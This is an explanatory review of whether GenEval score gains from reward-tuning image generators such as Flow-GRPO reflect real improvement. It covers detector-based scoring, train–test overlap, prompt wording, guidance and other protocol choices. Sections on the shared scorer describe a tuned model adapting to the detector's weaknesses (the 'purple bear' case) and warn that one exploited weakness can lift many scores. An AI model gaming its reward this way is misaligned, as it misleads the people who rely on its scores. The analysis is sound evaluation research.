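# Do compositional benchmark gains after reward tuning reflect real improvement in image generators?

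## How image generators are trained and graded on compositional prompts

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and the image generators inside GPT-4o and Gemini. These models draw convincing portraits and landscapes, but for years they did badly on compositional prompts, which combine several requirements such as objects, counts, colours and positions. A model asked for four dogs might draw three. Asked for a blue bench to the left of a green car, it might paint the bench green or put it on the wrong side. Paying people to check thousands of these images is slow and expensive, so researchers use automatic scorers to decide whether an image matches its prompt. One of the most popular automatically scored tests is GenEval, a 2023 benchmark of 553 short prompts covering six skills.

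Developers also use scorers for training. They start with a finished generator, called the base model, and have it draw many images. They then score the images automatically and adjust the network so that high-scoring images become more likely. Here, reward tuning means this process, and the tuned model is the resulting network.

Flow-GRPO, published in May 2025, is a reinforcement learning method for reward tuning. It raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator with freely downloadable weights, from 0.63 to 0.95. GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial system, scored 0.84. The training reward came from the same kind of detector-based checks that produce the GenEval score, so the model may have become much better at following instructions, learned what one particular detector accepts, or both.

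### GenEval on one prompt

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) builds every prompt by filling a template with words drawn at random from 80 object names, ten colours, the numbers two to four, and four relative positions (above, below, left of, right of). The object names are the classes of COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs from which most object detectors learn their categories. One possible prompt is "a photo of a red umbrella and a green cow". Suppose a generator responds with an image of a red umbrella and a brown cow in a meadow.

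The scorer first runs an object detector, Mask2Former, over the image. For each object it finds, the detector returns a class name, a confidence between 0 and 1, a rectangular box, and a mask, which is the set of pixels belonging to the object. The scorer keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3. It raises this threshold to 0.9 on counting prompts, because the detector tends to return too many low-confidence boxes when several objects of one kind stand together. The meadow image passes this step if the remaining detections include at least one umbrella and at least one cow.

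The scorer then checks colour. It crops the image to the box around the cow, uses the mask to paint everything else in the box flat grey, and passes the result to CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP compares the crop with a phrase for each of ten colours, such as "a photo of a green cow" and "a photo of a brown cow", and the best match decides the colour. Grey is not one of the ten, so the background cannot be mistaken for the object's colour. Here the umbrella is classified as red and the cow as brown, so the image fails. An image with three of its four elements right gets 0, the same as an image with none right.

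Position plays no part in this prompt. Had it read "a photo of a cow right of an umbrella", the scorer would have compared the centres of the two boxes. Writing $x$ for the horizontal centre of a box and $w$ for its width, the cow counts as right of the umbrella when

$$x_{\text{cow}} > x_{\text{umbrella}} + 0.1\,(w_{\text{umbrella}} + w_{\text{cow}}).$$

If the boxes are 200 and 300 pixels wide, the cow's centre must be more than 50 pixels to the right of the umbrella's. The same rule, using heights instead of widths, applies to above and below. The margin is needed because people do not see two overlapping objects as being to one side of each other. Ghosh and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 because it agreed best with their human annotators. The rule does not account for depth.

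Under GenEval's official rule, extra objects don't count against an image except on counting prompts, so three books and two laptops satisfy "a photo of a book and a laptop". A strict rule would accept only one book and one laptop, and Flow-GRPO's training reward reaches its maximum only at that exact count. The same images can therefore score differently depending on which rule the evaluator applies.

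To grade a model, Ghosh and colleagues generate four images per prompt, compute the share of correct images for each of six skills, and average the six shares. Each skill counts equally regardless of how many prompts it has, so a gain of 0.06 in one skill raises the overall score by 0.01. Changing the random seeds shifts the overall score by about 0.01 to 0.02. The best generator in their 2023 comparison, IF-XL, scored 0.61 overall. No model scored above 0.15 on relative position or above 0.35 on giving two different objects the right colours.

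*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a new run of the Flow-GRPO model on the official GenEval prompts, with scores for each skill. The total scores, 64.44% for the base model and 93.20% for the tuned one, are within two points of the original figures.

| Skill | Prompts | Example | Base model (%) | Tuned model (%) | Points added to the overall score (rounded) |
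|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a cow | 97.81 | 100.00 | 0.4 |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a cow and an umbrella | 80.56 | 98.99 | 3.1 |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four cows | 53.44 | 92.81 | 6.6 |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a green cow | 80.05 | 89.63 | 1.6 |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a cow right of an umbrella | 23.00 | 93.75 | 11.8 |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red umbrella and a green cow | 51.75 | 84.00 | 5.4 |
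| Overall | 553 | | 64.44 | 93.20 | 28.8 |

The gain on GenEval is very uneven across skills. About two fifths of it comes from position, which tests whether the model can put one COCO object to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. At four images per prompt, the base model placed the objects correctly in 92 of 400 images and the tuned model in 375. Most of the rest comes from counting and attribute binding. The base model could already draw a single ordinary object, so that skill had little room to improve.

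### How Flow-GRPO trains the model

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium turns random noise into a picture over a few dozen steps, each guided by the prompt. Normally only the starting noise is random, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. Reinforcement learning works by making choices that turned out well more probable, but a step with only one possible outcome has no probability to adjust. Flow-GRPO therefore adds a little fresh noise at every step, which makes each step a random choice whose likelihood can be calculated. The finished image results from a sequence of these choices.

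Training repeats one cycle. The model draws a group of images for the same prompt, and a scorer gives image $i$ a reward $R_i$. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

The update raises the likelihood of the steps that led to an image if its $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative. This comparison within a group gives Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was developed for language models, its name. If every image in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group, whether the images are all good or all bad.

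For that reason it helps to give partial credit. On counting prompts the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number the detector finds. A model that should draw four dogs and draws three earns $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. Suppose one group of four images contains four, three, three and two dogs. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75, so the image with four dogs gets $A = +1.41$, the one with two gets $-1.41$, and the two images with three dogs get zero and have no influence. GenEval itself would have marked the four images 1, 0, 0, 0. On colour and position prompts the reward follows the same idea, with part of the credit for the right number of objects and the remainder for the right colour or position.

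Nothing in this reward depends on whether the dogs look good. Four ugly dogs earn as much as four handsome ones as long as the detector finds them, and training on the reward alone can push the model towards strange pictures that happen to score well. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a term that grows as the tuned model's distribution of images moves away from the base model's (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). A coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. Jin and colleagues give the solution that this kind of objective has in theory:

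$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

The ideal tuned model draws each image $x$ with the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the base model gets a prompt right one time in four, and the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 otherwise. At $\beta = 0.5$ the odds of a correct image rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the share of correct images goes from 25% to 71%. At $\beta = 0.25$ the factor is about 55 and the share reaches 95%. (Both values of $\beta$ are illustrative.) Jin and colleagues point out that GRPO does not converge to exactly this solution, but the formula shows the direction in which the penalty pulls. The penalty favours images the base model could already draw, and an image with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability.

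Jin and colleagues also used the formula after training. At each drawing step, they combined the predictions of the base and tuned models, with a weight above 1 on the tuned model. In theory, this has the same effect as training with a smaller $\beta$. A weight of 1.4 raised the GenEval score from 93.20% to 94.35% without any change to the network.

Scores in this range do not require reward tuning. *RAISE* (2026) reports 0.94 on GenEval, including 100% on the two-object prompts, without any additional training. Its method works out the requirements of each prompt, checks candidate images against them with vision tools, and keeps refining. A score above 0.9 therefore describes the whole procedure for producing images and does not show how much of it the network has learned.

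### Judges that answer questions

A detector with 80 categories can't check whether an image shows a wet dog on a beach. For open-ended prompts, researchers instead score images with a VQA judge, a visual question-answering model that takes an image and a question and returns an answer. There are several common ways to turn those answers into a score, and they give quite different numbers for the meadow with the red umbrella and the brown cow.

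Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, have a language model split the prompt into elements and write two questions about each, one with "yes" as the right answer and one with several choices. A second model, which sees only text, tries to answer the questions from the prompt, and the method throws out those on which the two models disagree. The VQA model then answers the remaining $N$ questions from the image. The score is the share it gets right, with $a_i$ for the expected answer and $\hat a_i$ for the model's:

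$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i].$$

The umbrella prompt has four elements (umbrella, red, cow, green), which give eight questions if all of them pass the filter. If the judge is competent, the image fails the two questions about the cow being green and scores 6/8 = 0.75.

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, argue against splitting the prompt, because on intricate sentences the pieces stop making sense. From a prompt about one person who talks happily on the phone while another sits angrily, a leading decomposition method produced the question "is the someone happy?". Their own measure, VQAScore, uses a single question with the whole prompt inside it and reads off the probability that the model attaches to the answer "Yes":

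$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image}, \text{"Does this figure show '\{prompt\}'? Please answer yes or no."}).$$

For the brown cow, a judge might give "Yes" a probability of 0.30. Unlike a plain yes or no, this number reflects the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't show which element is wrong. *DEPICT* (2026), which also uses questions about separate elements, still computes one term of its score with VQAScore's original wording.

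Soft-TIFA, from Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, takes something from each. It uses one question per element, like TIFA without the duplicates, and keeps probabilities, like VQAScore. Because the prompts in that benchmark come from templates, the questions can come from templates as well, and no element goes missing. If $P_i$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the right answer on element $i$, the two versions of the score are

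$$\text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{AM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i, \qquad \text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{GM}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P_i\Big)^{1/N}.$$

If the judge's scores are 0.98 for the umbrella, 0.95 for its being red, 0.97 for the cow and 0.10 for its being green, the arithmetic mean is 0.75 and the geometric mean is 0.55. If the last score were 0.01 instead, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 0.73, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.31. Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean to estimate how many elements a model gets right and the geometric mean to estimate how many whole prompts it gets right. The geometric mean is closer to GenEval's all-or-nothing score, which was 0 for this image.

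T2I-CompBench, the other compositional benchmark that matters for reward tuning, uses several scorers. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) extends it to 8,000 prompts in eight sub-categories: colour, shape, texture, 2D positions, 3D positions, other relations such as "talk to", counting, and complex mixtures. Each sub-category has 700 prompts for training and 300 for testing. For colours, shapes and textures, a VQA model answers one question per object ("a red umbrella?", "a green cow?"), and the score is the product of the two probabilities of "yes". An object detector scores positions and counts, and CLIP scores the other relations.

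Huang and colleagues also tried a simple form of reward tuning, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2 on its own best-scoring images. To avoid training on the same metric later used for grading, they ran a version that took its reward from different models. Keeping the reward and the judge separate is harder now that one VQA model can serve as both. verl-omni's *FlowGRPO Trainer* (2026), a training library's manual, describes a Flow-GRPO run that trains the generator Qwen-Image to render text inside pictures, with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B as the reward. Kamath and colleagues use the same model as the judge for Soft-TIFA.

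### What "real improvement" could mean

People who argue over whether the rise from 0.63 to 0.95 is real often mean different things by "real". In the narrowest sense, improvement is real if people judge the tuned model's images correct more often than the base model's on the kind of prompt the benchmark contains, such as "a photo of a red umbrella and a green cow". Human verdicts are then the gold measure, and the GenEval score is an imperfect proxy because the detector sometimes disagrees with people. Kamath and colleagues asked three annotators whether each image matched its prompt and took the majority answer. They asked about image quality separately, so that a badly drawn cow would not count as a missing one. A model could pass this test without having learned anything that works outside the benchmark's templates.

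In a broader sense, real improvement means learning a skill that applies to any content. A generator that has learned "left of" should place a lighthouse to the left of a piano even if no training prompt mentioned either object. GenEval cannot test this, because all its prompts draw on the same 80 COCO objects, ten colours, three numbers and four directions. A network that had only learned good arrangements for those objects would score as high as one that understood spatial relations in general. Testing for the general skill requires content that the developers deliberately kept out of training. T2I-CompBench++ includes such content on a small scale for colours, shapes and textures. In each set of 300 test prompts, 200 reuse adjective–noun pairs from the training prompts and 100 contain new pairs.

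The last meaning, better pictures for the prompts people actually type, is the one most users would have in mind. Few of them want just a photo of four cows. Jin and colleagues illustrate prompts such as a puppy and a kitten together in a teacup, and a wide-angle view of Roman soldiers lined up before an arena. Someone who types these wants the right content in an attractive, natural-looking picture, and image quality can fall while a compositional score holds steady. The Flow-GRPO paper reports that on DrawBench, a set of general-purpose prompts, automatic quality scores stayed essentially unchanged during GenEval training, and scores from a model of human preferences were higher afterwards. Because these scorers are also automatic, more direct evidence would come from people who write their own prompts and choose between the base and tuned models' pictures without knowing which is which.

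## What training and test have in common

To judge a gain like 0.63 to 0.95, a reader can start by listing everything the training run shared with the test. Most of the list comes from the developers' description of their data, or from the training file if they released it. On GenEval the overlap can occur in four layers. For the test prompt "a photo of a red umbrella and a green cow", they are:

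- exact prompts: the training set contains this very sentence;
- templates: it contains other sentences of the same form, such as "a photo of a blue bench and a white dog";
- vocabulary: it contains umbrellas, cows, red and green, in whatever combination;
- the scorer: the reward comes from the same detector, colour classifier and pass rule that later grade the test.

### Exact prompts

If the test prompts appear in training, a generator can learn one good picture for each and fail on everything else. To prevent this, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generated its training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and then removed any that matched a test prompt, counting "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as the same prompt. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) checked the released training file and found 33,199 distinct prompts in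 its 50,000 lines, with none of the 553 test prompts among them.

There may be a small leak between training and test. "A cow right of an umbrella" and "an umbrella left of a cow" describe the same picture in different words. The position template can produce 80 × 79 × 4 = 25,280 prompts, and the training file contains 20,588 of them. Unless the filter also removed reversed versions of test prompts, most of the 100 position prompts in the test probably have one in training.

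This would matter little, because training on a particular prompt seems to add almost nothing, so memorized prompts do not explain the gain on GenEval. Zhang and Liu tuned their own copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a small budget, using only position prompts. They then tested it on 59 prompts whose objects had appeared in training, 50 from the training set and nine from outside it. After 78,000 training images it scored 0.53 on both groups, and after 95,000 it scored 0.52 on the trained prompts and 0.60 on the others. Nine prompts is a small sample, but the result makes sense because the run used each training prompt only about once. The released Flow-GRPO model behaves similarly on a second set of 256 prompts, about half of which are in its training file. On colours it scores 0.95 on both halves. The trained prompts score higher on counting (0.97 against 0.92), and the untrained ones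 score higher on two objects (0.97 against 0.92). Only position shows a larger gap, 0.92 against 0.82, and four difficult prompts account for it.

### Templates

Flow-GRPO uses the same prompt templates for training and testing. Every prompt begins with "a photo of" and continues in one of a handful of forms. A model that has learned to respond to these forms still has to draw the right picture for each prompt, so its score is valid for prompts worded this way. But the score may overstate how well the model follows the same requests in other words.

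Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PromptRL* whether these gains depend on how the prompts are worded. They had a language model paraphrase GenEval's prompts while keeping the meaning, then scored the models again. The model tuned with Flow-GRPO fell from 0.92 to 0.81. An untuned Stable Diffusion 3 model rose from 0.58 to 0.63, so the paraphrases were not harder to draw. The tuned model's lead shrank from 0.34 to 0.18, which means that nearly half of it depends on the original wording.

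A second experiment in *PromptRL* tests the reverse case. The method trains an image generator together with a language model that rewrites its prompts. When the generator saw only rewritten prompts in training, it scored 0.83 overall on GenEval's original wording and 0.51 on position. When two of every eight training images used the original wording, it scored 0.94 overall and 0.93 on position. With only one in eight, the overall score fell to 0.77. Wang and colleagues think the single image kept scoring lower than the rewritten ones, so training pushed the model away from the original wording. In both experiments, unfamiliar wording lowered the score by 0.11.

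### Vocabulary and the training mix

Training and test prompts use the same 80 objects, ten colours, three numbers and four positions. The objects and numbers allow 240 counting prompts, of which the test uses 80 and the training file contains the other 160. A model tested on "four cows" has usually been trained on "two cows" or "three cows". For single coloured objects, the test uses 94 of 790 possible prompts (GenEval excludes people from its colour prompts), and the training file contains 686 of the remaining 696.

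The score can still be accurate, since the model may have become good at generating cows and umbrellas, but the shared vocabulary can make its ability to count or place objects in general look stronger than it is. Liu and colleagues tested that general ability separately by training a model on 60 objects, and it scored 0.90 on prompts about the other 20.

The training file is also far from an even sample of the six skills.

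| Skill | Base model's GenEval score | Ratio in training | Lines in the file | Distinct prompts | Share of distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.24 | 7 | 20,588 | 20,588 | 62.0% |
| Counting | 0.50 | 5 | 14,706 | 160 | 0.5% |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 3 | 8,824 | 8,824 | 26.6% |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 1 | 2,941 | 2,941 | 8.9% |
| Colours | 0.81 | 1 | 2,941 | 686 | 2.1% |
| Single object | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
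| All | 0.63 | | 50,000 | 33,199 | 100% |

Liu and colleagues set the ratio according to the base model's accuracy on each skill, and the order matches the model's GenEval scores exactly. This is sensible engineering, but it also means they allocated training effort using the benchmark's own breakdown, with the most going to position, the skill with the most points to gain. The file also contains each counting prompt about 92 times and each position prompt once.

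The model never trained on single-object prompts such as "a photo of a cow", yet Zhang and Liu found that its success rate on them rose from 0.84 to 0.98 under the strict rule. Under the official rule, which tolerates extra objects, it rose only from 0.98 to 1.00. So the model had mostly stopped adding extra objects, such as a second cow, and it learned this from other kinds of prompts.

### The scorer

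The overlap in scorers is a more serious concern. Flow-GRPO draws 24 images per prompt in each training group. Suppose, for illustration, that six of them are correct and the detector accepts those six plus two that are wrong. All eight receive the full reward, so a quarter of the images that training reinforces are mistakes. When the same detector grades the test, it counts the same kinds of mistakes as successes. A scorer with different weaknesses would reject at least some of them.

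The shared scorer is a poor explanation for the whole gain. If the true success rate had stayed at 0.63 while the score rose to 0.95, about one in three tuned images would have to be wrong yet pass the detector, and anyone looking through the images would notice. But the shared scorer could easily account for a difference of two or three points between methods near the top.

Zhang and Liu describe a case where training did adapt to the detector. Given the prompt "a purple bear", the base model draws a purple toy. The detector labels toys as "teddy bear", a separate COCO category, so every image fails. The released model, trained with a KL penalty, still draws the toy and fails. A version trained without the penalty draws the animal and passes 32 times out of 32. Many people would have accepted the toy, so the score on this prompt went from 0 to 1 without much change in correctness. One colour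 prompt adds only about 0.2 points to the overall score, but the version without the penalty also put every image on the same pale background.

Training and test use slightly different pass rules, and the difference makes the benchmark gain smaller. Training uses a strict rule that requires the exact number of objects, while the official test rule allows extra ones. Zhang and Liu found no image among 53,000 that passed the strict rule and failed the official one. Of the base model's images, 13% pass the official rule only because it allows extra objects, compared with under 3% of the tuned model's. On the same images, the strict score rises from 0.51 to 0.91 and the official score from 0.64 to 0.94, so the official gain understates how much the model has improved at drawing the exact number.

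### Other methods that train on GenEval

Several later methods have the same overlap. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Flow-GRPO's setup but gives more weight to the early drawing steps, where random choices affect the reward most. Wang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO's training prompts. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RTDMD, which compresses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into a generator that needs only four drawing steps and trains it on the GenEval reward. *Flow-Map GRPO* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) does something similar for two fast generators based on FLUX. Wang and colleagues measured the score reported here for DiffusionNFT, which skips the random drawing steps Flow-GRPO needs. All the other scores come from each method's own paper.

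| Method | Starting model | Before | After | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.95 | 5,600 training steps |
| TempFlow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.97 | 3,800 training steps |
| PromptRL | FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.97 | with prompt rewriting; 0.94 without |
| RTDMD | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.94 | four drawing steps |
| Flow-Map GRPO | FLUX.1-lite, MeanFlow version | 0.50 | 0.85 | five drawing steps |
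| Flow-Map GRPO | FLUX.1-lite, sCM version | 0.45 | 0.80 | five drawing steps |
| DiffusionNFT | Stable Diffusion 3 model | 0.58 | 0.88 | measured by Wang and colleagues |

The training signal and the test agree so closely that this table mostly ranks methods by how efficiently they raise one score. He and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO had reached 0.88 at 3,800 steps and needed 5,600 to reach 0.95. A final score in this table therefore depends partly on when the developers stopped training. The table is useful for choosing an algorithm, but it is weak evidence that one of these generators follows instructions better than another, especially as the same method can get different scores in different papers (Wang and colleagues put Flow-GRPO at 0.92).

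A cleaner design is to optimize one signal and report another. Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on two scorers, one that predicts human preferences and one that measures how well image and text match, and also reported three scorers that were not part of the reward. All three scores rose, including ImageReward, which went from 1.08 to 1.30. When they tuned a larger model, FLUX.2 4B, they added GenEval to the rewards. Its GenEval score rose from 0.77 to 0.90, and its accuracy at rendering text, which they did not train on, rose from 0.64 to 0.69. The text gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that some improvement extended beyond the rewards. A GenEval gain would be equally good evidence if training had never used GenEval's detector.

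### Is a rule-based scorer a fair target?

Liu and colleagues call GenEval a "verifiable" reward, unlike learned models of human taste. This suggests a defence of training and testing with the same kind of check. Developers train language models to program by rewarding code that passes unit tests, then grade them on new problems, again with unit tests. Few people object, because the code is meant to pass the tests. Likewise, if a prompt asks for a cow to the right of an umbrella and the image shows that, the model has done its job, whichever program checked it.

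The defence works for the rules themselves, since whether one box lies to the right of another is a matter of arithmetic. But a unit test runs the code and compares the result with a known answer, whereas GenEval applies its arithmetic to a neural network's estimate of where each object is. The analogy holds only if those estimates are nearly always right, including on images from a tuned model. A low error rate on the generators of 2023 doesn't settle this, because training may push a model towards images that the detector gets wrong.

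The tests also have to cover what users care about, or something else has to protect the qualities they leave out. Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO with and without the KL penalty, and both versions scored 0.95 on GenEval. But their scores differed on DeQA, an automatic measure of distortion and other visual flaws on which higher is better. The base model scored 4.07, the version with the penalty 4.01 and the version without it 2.77.

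Each programming problem also comes with its own tests, so a trick that passes one problem's tests without solving it will usually fail on the next. GenEval uses one detector for all 553 prompts, so exploiting a single weakness in it can raise scores on many prompts at once.

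## Making two reported scores comparable

Two groups can use the same prompts and the same detector and still get different scores from the same network. A GenEval score also depends on how the evaluator ran the generator and which rule decided whether an image passed. Some of these choices move the score by a point, and one moves it by almost 40. Before subtracting one published score from another, a reader should check that both sides match on:

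- the pass rule, official or strict;
- the wording of the prompts, either GenEval's own or a language model's rewrite;
- guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture;
- sampling steps, the number of steps from noise to finished picture;
- resolution;
- images per prompt, and whether the score counts all of them or only the best;
- the average, over prompts or over skills;
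- for tuned models, the training budget and the training reward.

### One set of images, two pass rules

Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each of the 553 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and with the released Flow-GRPO model. They graded every image under both the official rule and the strict rule.

| Skill | Base, official | Base, strict | Tuned, official | Tuned, strict | Gain in points, official | Gain in points, strict |
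|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2 | 14 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 21 | 45 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 39 | 39 |
| Colours | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 11 | 18 |
| Position | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 73 | 78 |
| Attribute binding | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 31 | 42 |
| All prompts | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 30 | 40 |

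The rules give different results only for images with extra objects, which the base model produces much more often than the tuned model. The strict rule therefore lowers the base model's score by 13 points but the tuned model's by only 3, so the gain grows from 30 points to 40. The effect is largest on two-object prompts, because the base model often draws both objects plus an extra one. Counting scores don't change, because the official check on counting prompts already rejects images with too many objects.

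Both gains are correct. The official gain is the right one to compare with the published 0.63 and 0.95, which follow the official rule, while the strict gain is closer to what the training rewarded. Taking the base score from one column and the tuned score from the other misstates the gain as 27 points (0.64 to 0.91) or 43 points (0.51 to 0.94), even though the images are the same.

### Steps, resolution and averaging

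Zhang and Liu's strict scores were far below the published ones, so they also checked whether their sampling settings caused the gap. On a subset of 200 prompts, increasing the steps from 25 to 40 raised the base model's strict score from 0.50 to 0.52 and left the tuned model's at 0.91. Generating images at 1024 × 1024 pixels instead of 512 × 512 raised the base model's strict score by a similar amount. Under the official rule, the base model scored 0.65, 0.66 and 0.66 in the three settings. Steps and resolution therefore changed the overall score by 0.02 or less, and the pass rule explains the rest of the gap. But Zhang and Liu tested the larger size only on the base model, so the result may not hold for a tuned model trained only on small images.

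Scores for single skills changed more in this test. At the larger size, the base model's counting score rose from 0.54 to 0.61 and its colour score fell from 0.72 to 0.65. But the subset has only 14 counting prompts and 10 colour prompts, and Zhang and Liu generated four images for each at that size, so the changes are probably due to chance.

The choice of average matters even less. GenEval averages the six skill scores, while the bottom row of the table above averages over prompts. Averaging by skill changes the base model's official score from 0.64 to 0.65 and leaves the tuned model's at 0.94. The two averages are close because each skill has 80 to 100 prompts.

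### Guidance

Most text-to-image models run with classifier-free guidance. At each sampling step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}}).$$

When $w = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, which researchers call running without guidance. Zhang and Liu used $w = 4.5$. Guidance needs two network evaluations per step, so it doubles the computation for each picture.

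Guidance also raises Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score by 35 to 39 points, more than the 32 points Flow-GRPO gained from training. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.28 and 0.63. In the second paper's breakdown by skill, guidance raises the score on two-object prompts from 0.23 to 0.78 and on attribute binding from 0.08 to 0.52.

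The choice of baseline matters for methods that train and run without guidance, because their starting score is so low. Zheng and colleagues describe DiffusionNFT as raising GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98, a gain of 74 points. Anyone using the base model would have turned guidance on and started from 0.63, so their gain is 35 points. The tuned model also needs half as many network evaluations per step as the guided base model, but that is a gain in speed and shouldn't count as better prompt-following.

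Savani and colleagues tuned the same base model with Flow-GRPO on PickScore, a model that predicts which images people will prefer. This raised the base model's GenEval score from 0.28 to 0.60 without guidance, and from 0.63 to 0.68 with guidance of 4.5. The method and reward were the same, but the gain was 0.32 without guidance and 0.05 with it. Zheng and colleagues say this might happen because guidance already pushes images towards the prompt, and reward tuning can teach the network to do the same by itself.

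Once a model has trained on the GenEval reward, guidance affects its score much less. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same objective, with and without guidance, and got scores of 0.95 and 0.92 respectively.

Readers can therefore use the base model's score to quickly infer which protocol a paper used. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores between 0.63 and 0.66 with guidance and the official rule. A score near 0.5 suggests that the paper used the strict rule, and a score below 0.3 suggests that it didn't use guidance.

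### Prompt rewriting

A developer can also raise a score by having a language model expand each prompt before it goes to the generator. PromptRL, the method of Wang and colleagues, scores 0.97 with this step and 0.94 without it. Most of the difference comes from position (0.99 against 0.93), attribute binding (0.90 against 0.85) and counting (0.99 against 0.95).

PromptRL's 0.97 on GenEval comes from a generator paired with a prompt rewriter, a language model with three billion parameters trained on the same GenEval reward. Flow-GRPO's scores come from a generator alone, using GenEval's original prompts. Under those conditions, PromptRL scores 0.94, which is 2 points above the 0.92 that Wang and colleagues measured for Flow-GRPO. The headline score suggests a lead of 5 points. PromptRL also started from a much larger generator, FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, compared with 2.5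 billion for Flow-GRPO's.

Rewriting prompts doesn't help every model. RePrompt, which trains only the rewriter, raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.66 to 0.76. But when Wang and colleagues paraphrased GenEval's prompts, DiffusionNFT's score fell from 0.88 to 0.77, and Flow-GRPO's also fell by 11 points.

Using the same wording for a tuned and an untuned model can therefore favour one of them. Users can add a rewriter or leave it out, so someone choosing between the Flow-GRPO model and the untuned one should compare each at its better setting. Flow-GRPO then scores 0.92 on the original prompts and the untuned model scores 0.63 on the paraphrases, a lead of 29 points. Someone who wants to know what the network learned should compare the models on each wording separately.

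### One method, several scores

Papers report very different GenEval scores for the same method. *DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) adds to this variation because it reprints older results and also reruns DiffusionNFT. Most of the scores below make sense given what the model was trained on, how long it was trained, and how the evaluator ran it.

| Method | Score | Reported by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
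| Flow-GRPO | 0.97 | Wang and Pang | GenEval reward, 4,000 iterations |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | He and colleagues | GenEval reward, 5,600 steps |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | Wang and colleagues | GenEval reward; 1024 pixels, 20 sampling steps |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.88 | He and colleagues | GenEval reward, 3,800 steps |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.82 | He and colleagues | GenEval reward, 1,200 steps |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.68 | Savani and colleagues | PickScore reward, with guidance |
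| Flow-GRPO | 0.66 | Zheng and colleagues | text-rendering reward |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.54 | Zheng and colleagues | PickScore reward |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.98 | Zheng and colleagues | GenEval reward, about 1,000 iterations |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | Choi and colleagues | GenEval reward |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.94 | Zheng and colleagues | five rewards together |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.90 | Wang and Pang | GenEval reward, 210 iterations |
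| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | Wang and colleagues | 1024 pixels, 20 sampling steps |

Training budget explains the range from 0.82 to 0.95 for Flow-GRPO, and probably the 0.90 for DiffusionNFT. Budgets are hard to compare because a "step" or an "update" has no fixed size. One small run by Zhang and Liu made 415 updates from about 14,000 images, or 34 images per update. Wang and Pang's method made 400 updates with 1,152 images each, about 461,000 in total. GPU-hours are also hard to compare, since Choi and colleagues used H100 chips and Wang and Pang used A800s. The number of images the scorer graded during training is a better unit, and a reader can usually calculate it from the group sizes.

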